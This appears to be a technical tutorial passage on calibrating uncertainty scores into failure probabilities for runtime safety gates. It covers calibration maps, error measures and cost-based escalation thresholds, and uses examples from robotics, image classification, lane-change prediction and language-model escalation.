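# Calibrating uncertainty scores to failure probabilities for runtime safety gates

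## From uncertainty score to failure probability to gate

A runtime safety gate is a rule that decides, while a machine-learning system is running, whether its next answer or action may go ahead. Many gates depend on an *uncertainty score*, a number that the system computes as it runs and that should be higher when failure is more likely. The scale of the score means little on its own, since a score of 0.3 might correspond to failure three times in ten or once in a thousand. To find out which, an engineer has to compare scores with recorded outcomes, and this comparison is the core of calibration.

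In an invented example, a warehouse robot lifts parcels off a shelf and puts them on a conveyor belt. A neural network, the *model*, picks a grip, and just before the gripper closes, the software computes an uncertainty score between 0 and 10. The engineers define a *failure event* as the parcel not lying undamaged on the belt sixty seconds later. They ran the robot 1,000 times, with one parcel per run, and recorded each score and result. They used no gate, because a run that someone interrupts has no outcome to record. These runs form the *calibration set*, and none were used to train the model. From them the engineers fit a *calibration map*, a function that takes a score and returns an estimated *failure probability*, meaning the share of runs with that score that fail. Some papers instead use success confidence, which is one minus this probability.

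Then the engineers pick a *threshold*, here 25%, which should depend on how bad a dropped parcel is compared with an interruption. On each new run, the *gate* compares the estimated probability with the threshold. The gripper closes if the probability is below the threshold, and if it is above, the *fallback* is for a human worker to move the parcel.

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, proposed much the same arrangement for deep neural networks in general. Their "supervisor" rejects any input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and starts a safe process instead, such as stopping a self-driving car at the side of the street or sending an image to a human. It compares the raw score with a raw cut-off, without a calibration map, and rescaling both changes no decisions as long as the order of the cases stays the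 same. A gate can therefore run without probabilities, but nobody can weigh a cut-off of 6.5 on the robot's scale against the price of a broken parcel. That calculation needs a probability of failure, such as 25%.

### The failure event comes first

A failure probability is the probability of a particular event, with a unit and a time horizon. For the robot, the unit is one parcel and the horizon is sixty seconds. Suppose the warehouse manager cares instead about whole orders of ten parcels. If 8.2% of parcels fail, and fail independently, about 57% of orders contain at least one failure. A map fitted to parcels would therefore greatly underestimate the failure probability of orders, even though the robot and its scores haven't changed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines calibration separately for a single step and for a whole run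 of a language model that works through many steps.

In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to define the outcome and the time horizon, including how and when they assessed the outcome. The checklist's glossary also requires that no patient appear in both the training and evaluation data.

A study of mathematical forecasting shows how much the definition can matter. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, assign a probability to each, and then try to settle them. It solved 13 of 100. But eight of the problems already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, two of them the model's own, which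 leaves 11 of 92. Two of the 11 answers exploited conditions missing from the researchers' wording, so they were correct for the question as written but useless for the intended one. Three other entries did not state a clear true-or-false question. Excluding these five entries gives the main count of 9 of 87. A calibration map fitted to these records would differ depending on the count used.

### Where scores come from

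Engineers have six common places to look for a score.

- Output probabilities: a classifier's final layer, the softmax, gives every class a number between 0 and 1, and one minus the largest of them is a score; language models produce similar numbers for each token, or word fragment.
- Disagreement in an ensemble: several networks, each with its own training run on the same task, make a prediction, and the score rises as the predictions diverge.
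- Spread of repeated samples: a language model answers the same question several times and the score measures how far the answers scatter, preferably by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
- Stated confidence: the user asks the model how sure it is, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.
- Distance from familiar data: the score measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from its representations of known examples.
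- Probes on internal states: a small classifier reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is right.

None of these raw scores is a failure probability. Output probabilities look the most like one, since they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. In a small experiment with a single trained image classifier, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) found that the top output probability averaged 0.981 on 1,000 images, of which the network classified 92.4% correctly. Taken literally, those scores imply an error rate of about 2%, but the actual rate was 7.6%. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitors for systems such as cars and drones, concludes more generally that unaltered output scores cannot be used to detect failures, because networks produce wrong outputs with high confidence.

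With generated text, the probabilities and the failure also apply to different units. A code model assigns probabilities to individual tokens, but the failure event is that the finished program does not pass its tests. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, averaged the token probabilities of programs that CodeLlama, an open model with seven billion parameters, wrote for 1,140 Python tasks. The average was slightly higher for failing programs (0.956) than for passing ones (0.943).

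A model can state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage may not match how often it is right. The audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in answers that were right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when its source material was clean. Different scores can also disagree about the same answers. For the small models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities. Two scores that far apart cannot both be the probability that an answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity carries a well-calibrated signal of their own accuracy, along a direction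 almost unrelated to the one that governs their stated confidence, which may partly explain the mismatch. This finding favors probes, which are also trained on recorded outcomes, though they still need checking on fresh cases.

A distance score is not a probability. Gogulapati's misclassified images lay farther on average from the typical member of their predicted class than the correctly classified ones did (0.714 against 0.558), but a distance of 0.714 does not mean a 71% chance of error. Distance measures how unfamiliar an input is, and Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless while some familiar ones lead to errors. Agreement within an ensemble or across repeated samples can also be misleading. Five networks that learned the same mistake will agree, and a language model that gives the same wrong answer ten times shows no spread.

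### From the record to the gate

The robot's engineers sort their 1,000 runs into three groups by score. Before looking at the outcomes, they wrote down the failure rates they guessed from the scores alone.

| Score | Runs | Failures | Observed failure rate | Raw forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 12 | 2% | 5% |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 10% | 20% |
| High | 100 | 40 | 40% | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% | |

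The fourth column is the simplest possible calibration map, giving each run the failure rate of its group. With the threshold at 25%, the gate intervenes only in the high group. *Coverage*, the share of all runs that the gate lets through, is 90%. The *accepted error rate*, the share of failures among those runs, is 42 in 900, or 4.7%, down from 8.2%.

The same gate looks worse by other measures. It misses 42 of the 82 failures, a *missed-failure rate* of 51%. It also interrupts 60 of the 918 runs that would have succeeded, a *false alarm rate* of 6.5%. The 4.7% also excludes the 100 parcels that go to the human worker, who may drop some of them.

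Lowering the threshold to 5% would make the gate stop the middle group as well. The error rate among accepted cases would drop to 2%, but coverage would fall to 60% and there would be 330 needless interruptions. Because of this tradeoff, Weiss and Tonella insist on reading accuracy on the accepted cases together with the acceptance rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their plain softmax supervisor raised accuracy from 82% to 83% while accepting 97% of the images, and to 90% while accepting 80%.

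A designer with no failure records can still set a cut-off. For tasks without an explicit error tolerance, *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) suggests using a high percentile of the scores on validation data, such as the 95th or 99th. The gate then intervenes on the highest-scoring 5% or 1% of ordinary cases, regardless of how many of them would have failed.

### Calibration and ranking quality

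A set of forecasts is *calibrated* if, among the cases given failure probability *p*, a fraction *p* fail. The map from the table is calibrated on these 1,000 runs by construction. It may not be calibrated on the next 1,000, because with only 100 runs in the high group, chance alone could easily have produced 35 failures or 45. A forecast that gives every parcel the overall failure rate of 8.2% is also calibrated on these runs, but it is useless for gating because every threshold either lets all the parcels through or stops them all. Lin and colleagues make the same point about constant predictors in general.

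The constant forecast lacks *ranking quality*, the tendency of failures to score higher than successes. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting one half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, a constant forecast has 0.5, and the robot's three groups have 0.81. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the raw forecasts of 5%, 20% and 30% also get 0.81.

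A score can be poorly calibrated and still rank cases well, or the reverse. In the conjecture study, the model was poorly calibrated, with a mean stated chance of success of 0.617 and an actual success rate of 0.103. Yet its AUROC was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70. The forecasts could therefore have helped someone choose which problems to spend computing time on, but not predict how many would be solved, since they implied 54 solutions and the model produced nine. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. An order-preserving map can correct the probabilities, but it cannot rank failures above successes where the score did not.

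### Two measures of error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency. The analyst sorts *N* cases into bins by forecast and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin *b*, $\bar{p}_b$ their mean forecast and $\bar{y}_b$ the share that failed. For the robot's raw forecasts the gaps are 3, 10 and 10 percentage points, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.058.

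The choice of bins affects the ECE, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note about their own figures in *ConfidenceBench*. If the robot's engineers put all 1,000 runs in a single bin, the mean forecast would be 12% against an observed failure rate of 8.2%, and the ECE would fall to 0.038, because the forecast that was too low would partly cancel the two that were too high.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success:

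$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Here is how the three forecasts for the robot compare:

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% for every run | 0 | 0.0753 | 0.50 |
| Raw: 5%, 20%, 30% | 0.058 | 0.0673 | 0.81 |
| Fitted: 2%, 10%, 40% | 0 | 0.0628 | 0.81 |

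The useless constant forecast ties for the best ECE but has the worst Brier score, behind even the miscalibrated raw forecasts. In a standard decomposition, a forecast's Brier score is the constant's score (0.0753), minus a credit for separating risky cases from safe ones (0.0125 for both three-group forecasts), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.0045 for the raw forecasts and zero for the fitted ones).

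A Brier score should therefore be compared with a baseline. In ConfidenceBench, five of 15 language models scored worse on four-choice questions than a guesser who picks at random and always states 25% confidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang provide a clear example of calibration that improves the Brier score without making the forecast useful. On 378 short programming tasks, they fitted a curve from CodeLlama's average token confidence to the observed pass rate, which lowered the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. But CodeLlama passes 46% of those tasks, and a constant forecast of 46% also scores 0.248.

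An engineer cannot predict from either measure whether a particular gate will make the wrong decisions. At the 25% threshold, the raw forecasts do no harm because they put the same 100 runs above the threshold as the fitted ones. At 15%, a gate using the raw forecasts would also stop the middle group, adding 300 interventions, 270 of them on parcels that the robot would have delivered safely. At 35%, it would stop nothing, and all 82 failures would go through. The ECE is 0.058 in all three cases, but the error in the map affects the gate only when it puts the raw and fitted forecasts on opposite sides of the threshold.

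## Image classifiers: fitting the map from score to failure rate

The robot's calibration map was a table with three rows. Finer maps come mostly from work on classifiers, and since 2017 researchers have tested them on neural networks that label images. Image classifiers suit this work because a failure is simply a wrong label on one image, and public data sets contain thousands of labelled images for checking. For each image, the network computes one raw number per class, called the *logit*, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The score is again one minus the largest probability.

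*Histogram binning* is the robot's table with more rows, using bins of equal width or bins with equal numbers of images. It works if the failure rate is roughly constant within each bin and every bin holds enough images. With 100 images in a bin and a true failure rate of 10%, the recorded rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Ten such bins take 1,000 images, and about a third of the recorded rates will still be off by more than one standard error. Two images at opposite ends of a bin get the same probability, so a gate can put its threshold only between bins.

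### Fitting a curve

John Platt proposed a smoother map in 1999, for an older kind of classifier. *Platt scaling* assumes that the failure probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve in the score *s*:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}} .$$

The engineer chooses *a* and *b* by maximum likelihood, finding the curve that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. This is the same as minimizing the *log-loss*, which is the sum over all cases of the negative logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome.

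If ten cases with scores 1 to 10 have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 1 is a failure, the best-fitting curve climbs from 8% at the lowest score to 92% at the highest. Platt thought such curves were overconfident on small samples, so he smoothed the targets. With $n_1$ failures and $n_0$ successes, a failure counts as $(n_1+1)/(n_1+2)$ instead of 1, and a success as $1/(n_0+2)$ instead of 0. In this example the targets become 6/7 and 1/7, and the curve runs from 18% to 82%. With thousands of cases, smoothing makes almost no difference. It matters most when every failure in a small calibration set scores above every success, because the unsmoothed curve then becomes a vertical step that predicts only 0 or 1.

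Platt scaling needs far fewer cases than binning because it estimates only two numbers, and robotics researchers fit the same curve to labelled robot runs. But if the true relation isn't a logistic curve, more data won't correct the mismatch. Results also depend on whether the curve is fitted to the classifier's probabilities or to their logits. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 calibration experiments. On a large collection of two-class problems with tabular data, fitting to probabilities made forecasts worse than no calibration. Fitting to logits ranked first on two-class image problems, though with only 13 experiments. One likely reason is that a logistic curve in the logit can leave good probabilities unchanged (set *a* to 1 and *b* to 0), while a logistic curve in the probability always changes them.

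*Temperature scaling* has one parameter, a positive number *T* that divides all of an image's logits before the softmax. The engineer picks the *T* with the lowest log-loss on the calibration images. At *T* = 1, two classes with logits 4 and 0 give the top class a probability of 98.2%, so the failure probability is 1.8%. At *T* = 2, the logits become 2 and 0, and the failure probability rises to 11.9%. Confidence falls when *T* is above 1 and rises when it is below 1, but the predicted label stays the same because the order of the logits doesn't change.

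With more than two classes, however, the order of the images can change. Suppose one image has 62% on its top class and the other 38% spread evenly over eight classes, while a second image has 60% on its top class and 40% on one other. At *T* = 2, the first image's confidence drops to 31% and the second's to 55%. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly improve or worsen the ranking. It can't correct overconfidence at some scores and underconfidence at others, because a single *T* either raises confidence on every image or lowers it on every image.

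### Overconfident networks, then underconfident ones

Temperature scaling became the standard method through Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They took networks that were then state of the art, along with an older, smaller one called LeNet, fitted each map on a validation set, and measured ECE on separate test images with 15 bins. These are some of their results, in percent:

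| Images | Network | Images for fitting | Before | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 5,000 | 4.60 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 5,000 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 5,000 | 4.85 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 25,000 | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 1.86 |

The one-parameter method did best on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). Binning was slightly better on CIFAR-10, though it made LeNet's calibration worse. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible version of the one-parameter method, has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Fitted to 5,000 images, it raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 16.5% to 25.5%.

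The newer networks were overconfident, and Guo and colleagues linked this to greater size and weaker regularization (the penalties that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log-loss on test images rose.

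Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older and three newer network designs on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident. They fitted the maps on a tenth of the validation images. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated before scaling, which cut its ECE from 0.038 to 0.021.

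An overconfident classifier understates the failure probability, so the gate misses failures, while an underconfident one triggers needless interventions. If ConvNeXt were underconfident in every bin, its raw outputs would imply an error rate of about 23%, when the true rate was 13.8%.

A network may be overconfident or underconfident, and a correction fitted on one set of images may not work on new ones. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, temperature scaling fitted on clean images made calibration worse for EVA, one of the newer networks, when it was tested on the most heavily corrupted images. Its ECE was 0.034 higher than with no correction. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) found problems with a smaller difference between fitting and test images, in a study of brain-scan classifiers. The networks were underconfident, with fitted temperatures between 0.58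 and 0.68, and scaling lowered the ECE in eight of nine runs. But the Brier score and log-loss on the test set stayed the same or got slightly worse. The networks were 98–99% accurate on the validation scans used for fitting, and the test scans were harder, so the fitted temperatures made the networks overconfident. The method worked better in cervical cytology. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by the same team in which temperature scaling cut ECE by 85 to 95% for every network and ensemble size tested.

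### Isotonic regression by hand

*Isotonic regression* drops the assumption of a curve and keeps only the assumption that the failure rate never falls as the score rises. Among all maps with that property, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The usual algorithm, *pool adjacent violators*, starts with the raw outcomes in order of score. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging until nothing decreases. For the ten cases above:

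| Step | Values in order of rising score |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Pool cases 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Add case 5 to the pool | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Pool cases 6 and 7 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, 1 |

Isotonic regression produces a histogram whose bin edges come from the data. It can follow almost any rising shape, so it helps where a fixed curve fits badly. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) audited five models that predict which telephone customers will leave. It found that temperature scaling failed on tree-based models whose scores piled up in two peaks, and that isotonic regression gave the best calibration for four of the five models.

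Isotonic regression needs more data than temperature scaling. Hekler and colleagues found a version of it consistently better than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but on their four medical image sets, one of which has only 780 images in total, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable. Isotonic regression also creates ties, as binning does. Centered isotonic regression replaces the flat steps with straight lines between the middles of the blocks, and Berta and colleagues found that it beat the plain method.

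### Why a fitted zero is not safety

The first two cases in the example have a fitted failure probability of zero, but this estimate is based on only two successes. A gate that multiplies the fitted probability by the loss from an accident gets an expected loss of zero, however severe the accident, and lets the case through.

Suppose the true failure rate in this part of the score range is *p*, and that *n* cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

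$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

With no failures in *n* = 2 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.224, or about 78%. For larger *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The fitted values of 1 at the top of the range are no more certain, since three failures in three cases are compatible with a failure rate as low as 37%.

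| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Bounding the failure rate at 1% within a score range takes about 300 cases from that range, all without failures. Doing this separately for each of ten equal bins takes about 3,000 cases in total. If one case in a bin fails, that bin needs 473.

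For rare, severe failures, the number of test examples needed quickly becomes impractical. For example, a classifier that reads traffic signs for a fleet of cars might mistake a stop sign for something else. If engineers check 25,000 stop signs and find no such error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.012%. A fleet that passes a million stop signs a day could still misread 120 of them.

A cautious designer can have the gate compare the upper bound, instead of the fitted rate, with the threshold. But with 5,000 calibration images the bound never falls below 0.06%, so a gate with a threshold of 0.01% would stop every case. Refitting the map doesn't fix this. The engineers need more data, a milder and more common failure that reliably comes before the severe one, or a fallback that works even when the score is wrong.

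### Venn-Abers intervals

*Venn-Abers prediction* makes some of this uncertainty visible. For each new case, the software adds the case to the calibration set twice, once labelled as a success and once as a failure, and runs isotonic regression both times. The two fitted values for the new case, $p_0$ and $p_1$, form an interval. A gate that needs a single number can use

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1} .$$

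Suppose a new case scores lower than all ten in the example. If we label it a success, it joins the zeros, so $p_0 = 0$. If we label it a failure, it is a 1 followed by two 0s, and pooling the three gives $p_1 = 1/3$. The merged probability is 1/4, whereas plain isotonic regression would give zero. If there were 299 successes at the bottom of the range instead of two, the merged probability would be 1/301, or 0.3%.

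If the new case is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the combined cases is equally likely, the fitted value that matches the true outcome is guaranteed to be calibrated. Nobody knows in advance which of the two values that is, so the guarantee covers the pair and not the merged number. The interval between the two values also isn't a confidence interval for the failure rate. In the example, it runs from 0 to 33%, while the binomial upper bound for two cases without a failure is 78%.

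Venn-Abers does well on tabular data. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, applied five calibration methods to 21 kinds of classifier. Venn-Abers lowered the log-loss by 14% on average and Platt scaling by 10%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly, even though it lowered the Brier score by about 4%. Isotonic regression can fit probabilities of exactly zero or one, which probably explains much of the difference between its two results. A failure after a forecast of zero has a Brier score of one but an infinite log-loss, unless the software caps it. However, Venn-Abers more than doubled the average processor time for each prediction.

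### Measuring the error of a map

The ECE figures so far depend on how many bins the researchers used, where they put them and how many cases they had. If the bins are too wide, overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel and the measured ECE comes out too small, as with the robot's single bin. If the bins hold too few cases, the observed rate can differ from the forecast by chance alone. The ECE takes the absolute value of every gap, so these chance gaps add up and make the measured ECE too large.

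The second effect is easy to estimate. For a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts all lie close to *p*, with *N* cases in *B* bins of equal count,

$$\text{measured ECE} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{N}} .$$

With *p* = 10% and 15 bins, a model whose true calibration error is zero has an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 cases and about 0.007 on 20,000. Comparing the ECEs of two models on test sets of different sizes can therefore be meaningless.

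In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with confidence scores typical of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In repeated samples of 200 cases, they measured a large ECE. The bias can also lead an engineer to pick the wrong map. Choosing a calibration method by standard ECE gave the same result as choosing by a more careful estimate of the true error for only three of ten real networks. The choices matched for seven networks when ECE was computed with the largest number of equal-count bins for which the observed rates still rose from bin to bin.

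Equal-count bins generally gave less bias than equal-width bins. Image classifiers put most of their scores near one end. Gogulapati's network has an average top probability of 0.981, so most of its images would fall into the last of 15 equal-width bins, leaving the others nearly empty. The best number of bins grows slowly with the sample size. The chance error grows with $\sqrt{B/N}$ and the cancellation error shrinks roughly as 1/*B*, so balancing the two suggests about twice as many bins for eight times as much data. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived bounds on the bias for both kinds of bin and used them to find the number of bins that minimizes it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes estimating the chance error and subtracting it, but cautions that its correction for ECE is a heuristic.

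The Brier score avoids most of these problems when choosing a map. A map can't add information to a score, so if the Brier score improves on fresh cases by more than chance would explain, calibration must have improved by more than any loss in ranking quality. Berta and colleagues rank methods this way. In their results, binning methods do well on ECE but poorly on the Brier score, where smooth curves do best. On image problems with several classes, more than 80% of the methods beat the uncalibrated classifiers. The best method there was matrix scaling with penalties against overfitting, a corrected version of the method that failed badly in 2017.

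On tabular data the gains are less certain. On their largest set of two-class problems, no calibration method consistently beat leaving the probabilities uncalibrated. Manokhin and Grønhaug likewise found that the strongest classifiers seldom benefited. This may be partly because they took the calibration cases out of the training data, so each calibrated model trained on fewer cases.

### Anticipating lane changes

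*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) tests these maps on a task closer to a runtime gate, predicting whether a nearby car on a highway will change lanes, normally within the next four seconds. The model predicts another driver's maneuver rather than its own error, but an automated car could use the probability in the same way, slowing down when it crosses a threshold. The researchers used drone recordings of German highways, with 70% of the vehicle tracks for training, 15% for fitting the maps and 15% for evaluation.

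They tried two models of driver behavior, one built on Gaussian distributions and one on decision trees, and measured the ECE of the lane-change probability in ten bins:

| Map | Gaussian model | Tree model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.093 | 0.056 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Beta calibration | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.041 | 0.034 |

Beta calibration is a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling. All three maps helped, and none changed the models' accuracy by more than a percentage point. The uncalibrated tree model's error was larger than average when it gave a probability between 20% and 40%. Drivers changed lanes much more often than it predicted in that range, so a car that slowed down only above 40% would have missed many real maneuvers.

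Kılınç and colleagues call isotonic regression the best of the three methods, but their evidence is weak. Each evaluation sample had only about 480 cases. At that size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.045 by chance if its forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins. Real forecasts probably cluster near 0 and 1, which reduces this chance error, but gaps of 0.01 between methods are still too small to rank them.

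The Venn-Abers intervals were about three percentage points wide on average. Computing one took just over a millisecond, which is fast enough for recordings with 40 milliseconds between frames. However, the researchers point out that successive frames of the same car resemble each other, which breaks the assumption behind the intervals' guarantee. Thousands of frames from a few hundred drivers also don't count as thousands of independent cases in the binomial bound.

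A bigger obstacle to using these probabilities on the road is that lane changes are far more common in the evaluation set than on a real highway. The set contains equal numbers of left changes, right changes and cars that stay in their lane, so two-thirds of its cases come before a lane change. If that share were 5% on the highway, and the scores within each group looked the same as before, a forecast of 90% that was perfectly calibrated on the evaluation set would be followed by a lane change only about 19% of the time, and a car that slowed down at every such forecast would usually do so unnecessarily.

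## Language models that act or escalate: setting the threshold from costs

Slowing down for a lane change that never comes may still be the right decision, because a collision is far worse than losing a few seconds. A gate's threshold should come from comparing the harm of a missed failure with the harm of an unnecessary fallback. Language models are a good example for working out how to do this, because the fallback is often a person who takes over the decision, and that person's time costs money.

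Suppose a language model approves or rejects loan applications, and each wrong decision costs $c_w$. The gate can instead escalate an application to a loan officer, whose time costs $c_l$. Assume for now that the officer is always right. If the model's failure probability is $p$, letting it decide costs $c_w p$ on average, while escalating costs $c_l$ either way. The gate should therefore escalate when

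$$p > t = \frac{c_l}{c_w} .$$

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this is the only threshold that minimizes the expected cost when the probabilities are calibrated. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 25%, so the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

The warehouse robot's threshold was also 25%, with a dropped parcel costing $4 and an interruption $1. Its 1,000 runs cost $328 without a gate and $268 with a gate that stops only the high group. Stopping the middle group as well raises the cost to $448, because the worker's time on those 300 parcels costs $300 and prevents only $120 of damage.

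### Chow's rule and Elkan's cost table

The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studied pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the system should reject whenever its most probable class has a probability below 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 80%, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The rejection cost can also differ from case to case, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

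Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rejection rate. Lowering the threshold slightly below *t* rejects additional cases with a failure probability of *t*, so the error rate falls by *t* times their share of all cases. An engineer can therefore calculate the expected errors without labelling new cases, but only if the probabilities are calibrated. For the robot's 900 accepted parcels, the fitted map gives 42 expected failures, which is correct by construction, while the raw forecasts give 90. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds make sense if, for example, a classifier is overconfident about only one class.

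Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table with a cost for every combination of action and outcome, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. For the loan gate, the table is:

| | Model would be right | Model would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Let it act | 0 | $c_w$ |
| Escalate | $c_l$ | $c_l$ |

The two entries in the bottom row should be equal, because the officer's time costs the same whether the model's decision was right or wrong. A designer can easily make the mistake of entering zero for a wrong decision, reasoning that escalating it was the right thing to do. That would lower the threshold to $c_l/(c_l+c_w)$, which is 20% instead of 25% in the example. Elkan found this mistake in a cost table published with a well-known set of German credit data. The table gave refusing a loan a cost of 1 for a good customer and 0 for a bad one, although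 the bank's cash flow after a refusal is the same for both.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contain a similar mistake. The researchers trained a small model to predict whether a language model's content moderation decision is correct, calibrated its output, and escalated doubtful cases to human reviewers. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' wages and the cost of an error from lost customers, and got a ratio of about 0.64. By the rule above, the gate should escalate only when the failure probability exceeds 64%. But their cost formula adds $c_w$ for an error that gets through and also subtracts $c_w$ for one that a reviewer catches, which counts the error twice and halves the threshold for a calibrated score to 32%. When they tried different thresholds on held-out data, one near 50% had the lowest cost. The scores may have overstated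 the failure probability, because the researchers had discarded some correct decisions to balance the training data.

Elkan recommends this kind of trial when a score ranks cases well but is poorly calibrated. The engineer tests many cut-offs on labelled cases and keeps the one with the lowest cost, but has to repeat the search whenever the costs change. A calibrated probability stays valid when costs change, so the engineer only has to recalculate *t*. Sometimes the costs change with every case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs its full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is not. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

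Elkan's principle also covers gates with more than two options. *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognizes warehouse workers' activities from motion sensors, some of them faulty. The system can accept its own label, request a fresh reading from one sensor, or hand the case over, depending on the calibrated risk and the cost of each action. This cut the rate of unsafe acceptances from 33.0% to 13.8%. Expected cost was 24.7% lower than under a policy that chose actions at random with the same frequencies.

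### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose the calibration map gives a failure probability of *p* to a group of cases that actually fail at rate *q*. If *p* and *q* are on the same side of *t*, the error in the map costs nothing. If *p* is below *t* and *q* above it, the gate lets through cases that cost $c_w q$ each, when escalating them would have cost $c_l = c_w t$. If *p* is above *t* and *q* below it, the gate pays $c_w t$ to avoid an expected loss of only $c_w q$. In both situations,

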